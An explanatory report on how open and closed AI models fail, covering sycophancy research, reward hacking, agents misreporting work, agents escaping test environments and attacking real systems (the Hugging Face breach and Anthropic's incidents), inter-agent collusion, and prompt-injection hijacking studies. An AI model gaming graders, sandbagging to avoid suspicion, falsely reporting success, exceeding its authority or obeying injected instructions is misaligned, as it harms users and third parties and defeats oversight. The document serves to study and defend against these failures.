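On FindStatBench, open and closed models mostly failed in the same ways. The best open model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote programs that were right on 55% of the hidden test cases, and the best closed model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote programs that were right on 56%. All eleven models did worse at transforming one mathematical object into another than at calculating a number from an object. The leading models of both kinds scored under 5% on binary trees. Dan attributes this to the structure of the objects, but binary trees are standard material in programming courses, so the benchmark's notation may be part of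 the cause.

Dan chose inexpensive closed models, so the near-tie doesn't mean that the best open models reason as well as the best closed ones. The scoring also helped the gpt-oss models. When they ran out of room, Dan looked for a finished program in their reasoning and scored that instead.

The models didn't all solve the same tasks. gpt-oss-120b solved 28 that all four closed models failed, but chance is a simpler explanation for this than a difference in reasoning. Taking the best result for each task from all eleven models would raise the share of solved tasks by about ten percentage points over the best single model, and Dan got an equally large gain by giving one mid-tier model five attempts.

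Open and closed models fail spatial tests at different rates. Open models trail closed ones by about seven months on Epoch AI's furniture test. On the floor-plan test, the open model Kimi K3 ranks 20th of 34, below Claude Opus 5 but above the older closed models GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. If open models had a distinctive spatial weakness, Kimi K3 would probably rank below all three.

Publishing the weights matters more for what users can do about a failure. Someone running an open model can read its reasoning, as Dan did, set their own output limit, and retrain the model to better handle tasks given in stages.

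## Why do models agree with users who are wrong?

A model can reason its way to the right answer and then drop it because a user disagrees. This is one form of sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering a user when doing so makes the answer less accurate or the advice worse. It happens partly because people tend to rate agreeable answers slightly higher, and training can turn that preference into a strong habit. Sycophancy varies widely among open models and among closed ones. Crude attempts to remove it can make a model ignore good evidence.

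### When is agreement a failure?

| Situation | Sycophantic response | Justified response |
|---|---|---|
| A user objects to a correct answer without giving a reason | Drop the answer | Check it and keep it, but change it if the user supplies good evidence |
| A question rests on a false premise, such as how antibiotics cure flu | Answer as if the premise were true | Correct the premise, then help with the underlying problem |
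| A user describes lying to a friend | Tell the user it was the right thing to do | Acknowledge that the user is upset, and say that the friend deserves an apology |

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou et al., 2026) distinguishes caving to pressure from changing an answer for a good reason. In one example, a model correctly identifies Brendan Canty as a musician, then switches to "poet" when the user merely asks if it is sure. In another, a model attributes a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky, then corrects this to Max Bruch after the user supplies a reference note. A test that counted every changed answer as sycophancy would count this correction as a failure.

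Agreeing with a false premise can be dangerous in medicine. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites 2025 experiments in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. It is harder to test whether models excuse a user's poor conduct because there is no fact to look up, so researchers usually compare a model's verdict with people's.

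Ordinary politeness changes how a model words an answer, and it does no harm as long as what the answer says stays the same. For example, a model can kindly warn someone that a business plan will lose money.

### How ratings become a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace the usual explanation through three steps:

1. A developer shows people pairs of answers to the same prompt and asks which is better.
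2. The developer trains a reward model, a program that scores answers so as to predict these choices. If people favour answers that agree with the user, those answers get higher scores.
3. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the language model agrees more often.

The third step can magnify a small bias. In an idealised version of the training, the software multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's score and *β* is how hard the training pursues high scores, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose that all answers agreeing with a false claim have one score and all answers correcting it have another. If a share *q* of people prefer the agreeing answer, a standard reward model sets the gap between the scores at ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), and training multiplies the odds of agreement by (*q*/(1 − *q*))^*β*. For a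 model that initially agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, this gives:

| People who prefer the agreeing answer | Agreement after training, *β* = 1 | *β* = 5 | *β* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 27% | 65% | 94% |

The same training that magnifies a slight preference for agreement will nearly eliminate sycophancy if people slightly prefer corrections. The result also depends on how often the model agreed with the false claim before training. A model that is sure of a fact and agrees with the false claim only 0.1% of the time would do so less than 1% of the time after training with *q* at 60% and *β* at 5.

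Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model generate several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. Correcting answers scored higher on most prompts, however, so this mechanism doesn't make a model agree with everything.

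### How strong is the preference for agreement?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for the bias in three sets of human choices. They used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The model's judgments of inappropriate agreement matched those of human reviewers about 92% of the time. The table's last column shows the gap between "more" and "less" for false claims about morals or relationships.

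| Dataset | Preferred answer agrees more | Equally | Less | Gap for false moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

The preference for agreement is small overall and often strongest where the user is right, which weakens the idea that people simply reward flattery. This preference could still lead models to agree with users who are wrong, because training can magnify a small bias. A reward model may also learn from many examples with correct users that agreement is good in general, and then favor it when the user is wrong.

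The bias seems to depend partly on who rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues suspect it is worse when people judge answers to their own questions, because they may share the misconception in the question. Chatbot Arena collects ratings this way and has by far the largest gap for false moral claims. But the datasets also differ in other ways, and HH-RLHF, where paid workers imagine having written the request, has a larger overall gap than Chatbot Arena.

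Developers also use language models to judge answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write criteria for 20 desirable values, such as empathy and supportiveness. Some of the criteria encouraged sycophancy without mentioning it. Those for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of training on such criteria, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% with criteria that favoured the opposite values. The effect is modest even though the team had picked the values most likely to produce it. Another 20 values, chosen at random, had mixed effects.

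### Some of it starts before anyone rates an answer

Human ratings can't be the whole explanation. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, ranging from pretrained models to finished assistants. They gave each version multiple-choice questions and measured how the probability of each option changed when the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B".

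Every pretrained model already shifted towards the claimed answer, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. This makes sense for a program that predicts text, because what an expert says in a document is often a clue to what comes next.

Models began giving in to users' objections later in training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers. Finished assistants gave up more than half of the correct answers they had given with low confidence, and between 6% and 52% of those they had given with the highest confidence. This tendency was present after training on example conversations, before preference training. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family and increased it in OLMo 2. The example conversations may contain many assistants that apologise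 and accept a correction, but the experiment couldn't identify which part of the training was responsible.

The same experiment shows why a low rate of changed answers can be misleading. Later training made models much surer of their answers, so a claim in the prompt changed fewer of them even when it shifted the probabilities as much as before. This certainty makes models less likely to accept bad suggestions, but also less likely to accept corrections when they are wrong. Yao and colleagues mainly tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that replied with a single letter, and models that reason before answering could behave differently.

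### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the model praised almost any idea uncritically and even supported delusions, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

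OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of why an update made its model more sycophantic. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The update did well on the standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update.

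By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. It also admitted that it had not announced the update proactively.

The case fits the explanation based on ratings, although OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up signal. The case also shows an advantage of closed models, because OpenAI could replace the faulty version for everyone within a day, whereas a developer can't replace copies that users have downloaded.

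### What agreement does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how often 11 models, four closed and seven open, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They used three sets of prompts:

- On 3,027 requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and models did so 48% more.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, models sided with the writer 51% of the time.
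- On 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature, models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The study's headline figure is that models endorsed actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% appears to mean percentage points, because the charts show each model's difference from the human rate. If so, models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the advice requests. The rates exclude answers that neither endorsed nor rejected the action, and a typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the advice requests.

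The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read an AI reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table compares participants who got sycophantic replies with those who didn't.

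| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those given sycophantic answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Neither a warm tone nor the label on the reply significantly changed these effects. Participants also rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. A developer who trains on users' ratings would therefore reward the answers that made people less willing to apologise.

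The experiments had no neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as approval, so the results can't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. The experiments also measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not whether they later made up with the other person.

### Are open models more sycophantic?

At first sight, the broadest comparison suggests that open models change their verdicts to agree with users more often than closed models do. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, asked 17 models whether everyday choices were good or bad, and kept the topics on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. In a new conversation, the user then expressed the opposite preference. All eight closed models reversed their verdict at most 17.5% of the time, but only two of the nine open models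 did so that rarely. The rates ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, a closed model, to 55.7% for Mistral-7B, an open one.

The open models were small, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and mostly from older generations, while the closed ones included much newer releases such as Gemini 3.6 Flash. More capable models generally reversed less often, so size and age could explain much of the gap between open and closed models. Gemma-2-2B reversed 51.7% of the time and Gemma-2-9B only 8.1%, a difference that openness can't explain because both are open models from the same Google family.

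Closed models differ widely too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 12 closed models and two open Llama models on 3,298 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement. The rate of unwarranted agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% and averaged about 22% across all 14 models. The closed models averaged at least about 17%, even assuming both Llama models were at the top of the range. Several Claude models were close to zero. The researchers work for Meta, which makes the Llama models.

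Yao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that training after pretraining matters, because two of the model families they tested contain open models of the same size, built from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 model. When a user suggested a different answer, Meta's own assistant gave up nearly all of its most firmly held correct answers, while the Tülu 3 versions, trained by another team, gave up between a third and three quarters of theirs.

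Better comparisons are scarce partly because closed services hide the probabilities that some methods need. This is one reason *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) tested only open models. Much of the detailed research therefore covers small open models and provides little evidence about how the largest ones behave.

Information about the user can also make a model more likely to agree when it shouldn't. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of seven percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Any host can add a memory feature that inserts such profiles, whether the model is open or closed.

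### Reducing sycophancy without needless contradiction

A fix for sycophancy has to preserve agreement with users who are right. Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward when a model agrees with a false claim, by just enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. This requires a reliable detector of such agreement, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The researchers proved that this penalty changes the training result as little as possible, but they haven't yet tested it in a full training run.

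Ma and colleagues measured the cost of training directly. They trained four small open models to keep correct answers under pressure, then checked whether the models still corrected wrong answers when given evidence. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking test show what can go wrong:

| Training | Correct answers given up under pressure | Wrong answers corrected after seeing evidence |
|---|---|---|
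| Resist pressure only | Down 32.9 points | Down 48.9 to 53.7 points |
| Resist pressure and accept evidence | Down 26.4 points | Up 0.9 to 9.7 points |

Training on both skills kept most of the benefit and avoided the drawback here, but did not work dependably. It improved both skills on three of four tests for this model, but on only one of four for Qwen3-8B, which had caved least to begin with. Training Qwen3-8B only to resist pressure made it cave more on all four tests. Many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which helps explain why suppressing one often harms the other.

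Adjusting a model's internal calculations as it runs has a similar drawback. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) cites an analysis in which an adjustment meant to reduce sycophancy also made the model agree less with users who were right. Its own experiments suggest that letting the model reason before it replies can help, because an objection given without reasons can then prompt it to find a real mistake.

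Users can avoid one trigger for agreement by asking for the model's assessment before they reveal their own view. If they later object, they will learn more by giving a reason or a source than by asking whether the model is sure.

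## How do models go wrong when they act as agents?

A user can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent can act on its own mistakes by deleting files, sending messages or running code. Agents sometimes cheat on tasks, report work they haven't done, go beyond what their users authorised, or follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in an email or document. Both open and closed models fail in these ways. The models that cheat least and are hardest to hijack with hidden instructions are closed, but some closed models do worse than open ones. Training and the surrounding software therefore explain more of the difference between models than openness does.

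### Why training rewards cheating

Reward hacking, where an agent satisfies the test without doing the task, is older than large language models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes language models that tried to raise their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code. OpenAI has since found an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package but instead broke through its testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward.

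A program that checks only the result gives a successful cheat the same score as an honest solution, so reinforcement learning strengthens both. How quickly cheating spreads depends on how hard the honest route is. Suppose that honest attempts pass the test with probability *h* and cheating ones with probability *c*, and that after each round of training the model uses each approach as often as it appeared among the passing attempts. Each round then multiplies the odds of cheating by *c*/*h*. For a model that starts by cheating on 1% of attempts, with *c* at 90%, this gives:

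| Share of attempts that cheat | Honest attempts pass 90% of the time | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| After one round | 1% | 3% | 8% |
| After two rounds | 1% | 8% | 45% |
| After three rounds | 1% | 21% | 88% |

Real training changes a model more gradually than this example does, and it also improves the model's honest attempts. But the example shows why hard tasks encourage cheating, especially impossible tasks, where only attempts that cheat can be rewarded.

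*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Simple changes to close loopholes cut cheating by 88%, from roughly 6.5% of attempts to 0.8%, without reducing success on the tasks. In 72% of cheating cases, the model explicitly justified the shortcut in its written reasoning, often as legitimate problem-solving.

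### Working for the grader

Training can also teach a model something more general than a particular cheat, which is to work out what the grader wants and supply it. The grader is whatever program or model scores the attempts. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developer intends behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two as follows:

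1. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other learned the reverse.
2. They gave both copies coding tasks that forced a choice between finishing the task and keeping a promise to a supervisor.
3. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise. A large gap means that the model's behaviour depends heavily on what it believes the grader rewards.

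The models were saved versions from a training run of OpenAI's closed model o3. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes grader rewards completion | Believes grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

During the same run, the model also increasingly chose the coding style it believed the grader liked over the one it believed users or developers liked, though how strongly varied between tests. The run had no safety training, so these rates don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The invented documents mentioned honesty often, which may also have made the models more honest in general, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

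The researchers found the same tendency in an open model, gpt-oss-120b. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and by 86 points in a version trained to reward-hack. The mechanism does not depend on whether the developer later publishes the weights.

Training on more varied tasks may not remove reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores as well as one that follows the developer's intentions, so training does not penalise it. The two models behave differently when the grader is absent or mistaken, or when a model detects that it is being tested.

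### How often do agents cheat?

The AI security company Gray Swan tests 20 models for reward hacking in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, using 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks, and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

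The table combines Gray Swan's own figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). All eight models are closed.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
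| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but InternetUA notes that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did even worse. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) gives as its headline finding that open models fared worst, which needs qualifying for this test. Cheating rates for Google's three closed models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, which suggests that a model's training matters much more than whether its weights are public. Still, the open developers seem to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic in training models not to cheat.

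Thaman's results are consistent with this. Rates ranged from 0% for the closed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an open model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning without first training it on example conversations.

Telling a model not to cheat doesn't reliably stop it. In one test included in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a model cheated 80% of the time with the original prompt and 95% of the time when the prompt asked it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

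GLM-5.3 had a similar problem when it broke its instructions in Irregular's tests. As Pogorelec explains, Irregular first asked the model to find flaws researchers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs examined, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the result. This broke no rule, and Irregular had seen closed models do it too. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly prohibited the model from writing out memorised code, but GLM-5.3 repeatedly wrote it out word for word and used it to reach correct answers.

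Irregular calls this a form of reward hacking. A simpler explanation is that a model trained to continue text tends to reproduce passages it has memorised, even when told not to. Either way, the model reaches its answer by a method the user ruled out. The comparison with closed models covers only the tests that allowed memorised code, so it doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 breaks instructions more often.

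Cheating can also spread between agents that work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

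The habit also carried over to new tasks. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. A language model bases each step on the text it is given, so a teammate's cheat acts as an example. Deleting a cheat from the shared record is therefore probably safer than leaving it with a warning.

### Reporting work that wasn't done

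An agent's final report may not match what it did. The model generates the report like any other text, and even if it has a record of its actions, nothing forces the report to agree with that record. Work logs and finished projects usually end with a statement of success, which makes the model more likely to write one even after a failure. In a long task, the agent can also lose track of which steps it completed.

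Training can make this worse if the grader reads the model's report but can't check all of the work, because a convincing claim of success then scores as well as real success. Højmark and colleagues note that a reward-seeking model with a flawed grader will pursue the appearance of correctness over correctness itself. They cite a case from Anthropic's testing in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

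Asking the agent what it did may not help. AISI tested five frontier models on cyber tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most wouldn't admit it when asked. Faisal describes how, in Gray Swan's tests, the agent that deleted the other team's file finished without filing a report.

How far a user can trust a report of success depends on both the agent's ability and its honesty. If an agent completes a share *p* of its tasks and claims success on a share *f* of those it fails, the proportion of its success reports that are true is

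*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If an agent completes 70% of its tasks and claims success on 80% of its failures, about one in four of its success reports is wrong. If it claimed success on only 20% of its failures, about one in 13 would be wrong, even though it completed no more tasks.

These cases show that false reports happen, but not how often in ordinary use. They also don't allow a fair comparison of open and closed models. Since both kinds learn to write reports in the same way, both probably have the problem. The best protection is to check the result itself, for example by opening the file or rerunning the tests, instead of asking the agent whether it has finished.

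### When agents exceed their authority

Users rarely list everything an agent must not do. If training has mainly rewarded finishing tasks, an agent tends to interpret gaps in its instructions in whatever way lets it continue. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories and classed 43.4% as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.6% as unauthorised access. It rated the harm as negligible or minor in 79% of cases and severe in 3.4%. The reports are unverified complaints, so they suggest what kinds of harm agents cause, but not how often.

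The most serious known cases come from cybersecurity tests, where developers tell a model to attack something and they switch off some of its safeguards to measure its full ability.

#### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, running on closed models, escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

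According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble started two months earlier, on 8 May, when an agent in training tried to get around a block on online files it needed for a task. Other agents soon began leaving one another notes on a shared server, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the agents' notes, but the staff decided they didn't need to stop the test.

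The agents' heavy use crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again. Between 10 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion, and analysed it with the open model GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

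OpenAI identified four patterns of behaviour behind the breach:

- **Reward hacking.** The agents were looking for the test's answers online. Attempts to find hidden files and probe the limits of the system had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and training had then reinforced them.
- **Persistence on seemingly impossible tasks.** OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.
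- **Unauthorised communication.** Agents that were supposed to work alone shared discoveries and divided up the work. OpenAI thinks this grew out of training in which agents were allowed to cooperate.
- **Adopting other agents' goals.** One agent reasoned that it shouldn't harm a real service, then went ahead after another posted "GO". Others saw what was happening and refused to join in.

Much of the attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but they continued the attack for days because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this.

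OpenAI also blamed missing safeguards. The programs it uses to monitor models' reasoning were not running during these tests. If they had been, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In a later test, running a model with ChatGPT's normal software and hidden instructions could make it over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure. These protections are separate from the model, so someone who downloads an open model would have to build their own.

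#### Anthropic's four cases

The breach prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in July, and the company found a fourth in August. In each case, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompt also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

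| Closed model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, and reached a database with several hundred rows of data | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | Kept insisting that it was in a simulation |
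| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered real systems, or about one in 23,500. The search included every run that *could* have had internet access, so this rate isn't a good estimate of how often a model misbehaves when it has the chance.

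In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had been told that everything was simulated. In September, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence to justify carrying on, and had pursued the task recklessly.

Experiments with Mythos 5 support the later view. Researchers restarted the model from points in the incident and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more risk of real harm but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. The internal research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it usually continued the attack in reruns.

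Newer models did better in a simulated version of these situations. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because, before doing harm, the newer models always said, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. The company couldn't find a single cause in training, but adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning.

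Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate AISI test in which Mythos 5 was intentionally given internet access and took unauthorised actions. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI and OpenAI disclosed further cases in early August, including an agent that faked identities to plant malware and another that broke into a real website.

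All the models named in these incidents are closed, but this is weak evidence that open models are safer. The most capable attackers have been closed models, whose developers had complete records to search. Nobody has such records for an open model running on thousands of private computers. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable ability soon, and the causes it identified, such as rewarded cheating and persistence, could arise in any model trained the same way.

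### Hijacked by an email

In agent hijacking, the harmful instructions come from an outsider. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise their inbox, and one of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's passwords. The model receives the user's request and the email as parts of the same sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where each part came from and train the model to treat emails as information instead of commands, but a cleverly worded message can overcome this learned tendency.

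NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reports that agents using R1-0528, the most secure of DeepSeek's open models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using leading American models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole login details. The announcement also promotes American AI, but later CAISI tests were more favourable to a Chinese model.

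In July 2026, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in a simulated office with emails, calendars and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks and used whichever worked best against each model in each situation. None hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept adapting its attacks to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attacks than the other open models but fewer than the American closed models. A perfect score against known attacks can therefore be misleading, since real attackers can also adapt.

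The adaptive test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it. The closed models also had their developers' system-level safeguards switched on, while CAISI ran GLM-5.2's downloaded weights on its own servers. This setup reflects how people may use the models, but it can't show how much of the gap comes from the models themselves.

Closed models can be hijacked too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They succeeded against every model at least once, and even rare failures matter when attackers can easily try again. Success rates differed sharply between models, and more capable models weren't always harder to hijack. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on less robust ones too, but not the other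 way round.

### How much depends on the software around the model?

In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested complete agents, each made up of a model and the software framework that gives it tools and manages its work. They built more than 50 simulated services, including versions of Gmail, Slack and PayPal. An attack counted as successful only if it achieved its whole goal, such as transferring money. A program checked this in the simulated service instead of relying on the agent's report.

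The table gives the results for 1,998 hijacking tasks, 1,878 tasks in which the user was the attacker, and 2,806 tasks without an attack.

| Framework and model | Kind | Hijacked | Misused by its user | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | Closed | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, gpt-oss-120b | Open | 28.5% | 46.5% | 36.2% |
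| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | Closed | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | Closed | 40.0% | 51.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | 41.7% | 59.6% | 83.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | Closed | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 55.7% | 47.9% | 87.0% |

Moving GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's framework to OpenClaw reduced hijacking by 11 points and lowered performance on ordinary tasks by only two points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the framework is the dominant factor for most agents. But in their own results, replacing DeepSeek V4-Pro with GPT-5.5 inside OpenClaw reduced hijacking by 24 points, which suggests that the model matters at least as much.

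The open model gpt-oss-120b looks fairly secure only because it is not very capable. It went along with most attacks but often failed to complete them, just as it failed most ordinary tasks. A more capable model that went along with attacks as often would be more dangerous.

These rates are much higher than a typical malicious email's chance of success, because the researchers kept only attacks that had already worked on another agent, which used GPT-5.1 with OpenAI's framework. This selection probably makes the other GPT models in that framework look worse than they would against attacks designed for, say, Claude.

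Instructions hidden in an add-on skill, a package of directions that extends what an agent can do, hijacked the GPT-5.4 agent 83% of the time, compared with 22% for instructions hidden in ordinary data such as emails. Agents were more vulnerable in email and calendar programs than in financial ones. Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's frameworks frequently carried out a harmful action and then replied with a refusal, so a user who read only the reply could wrongly conclude that nothing had happened.

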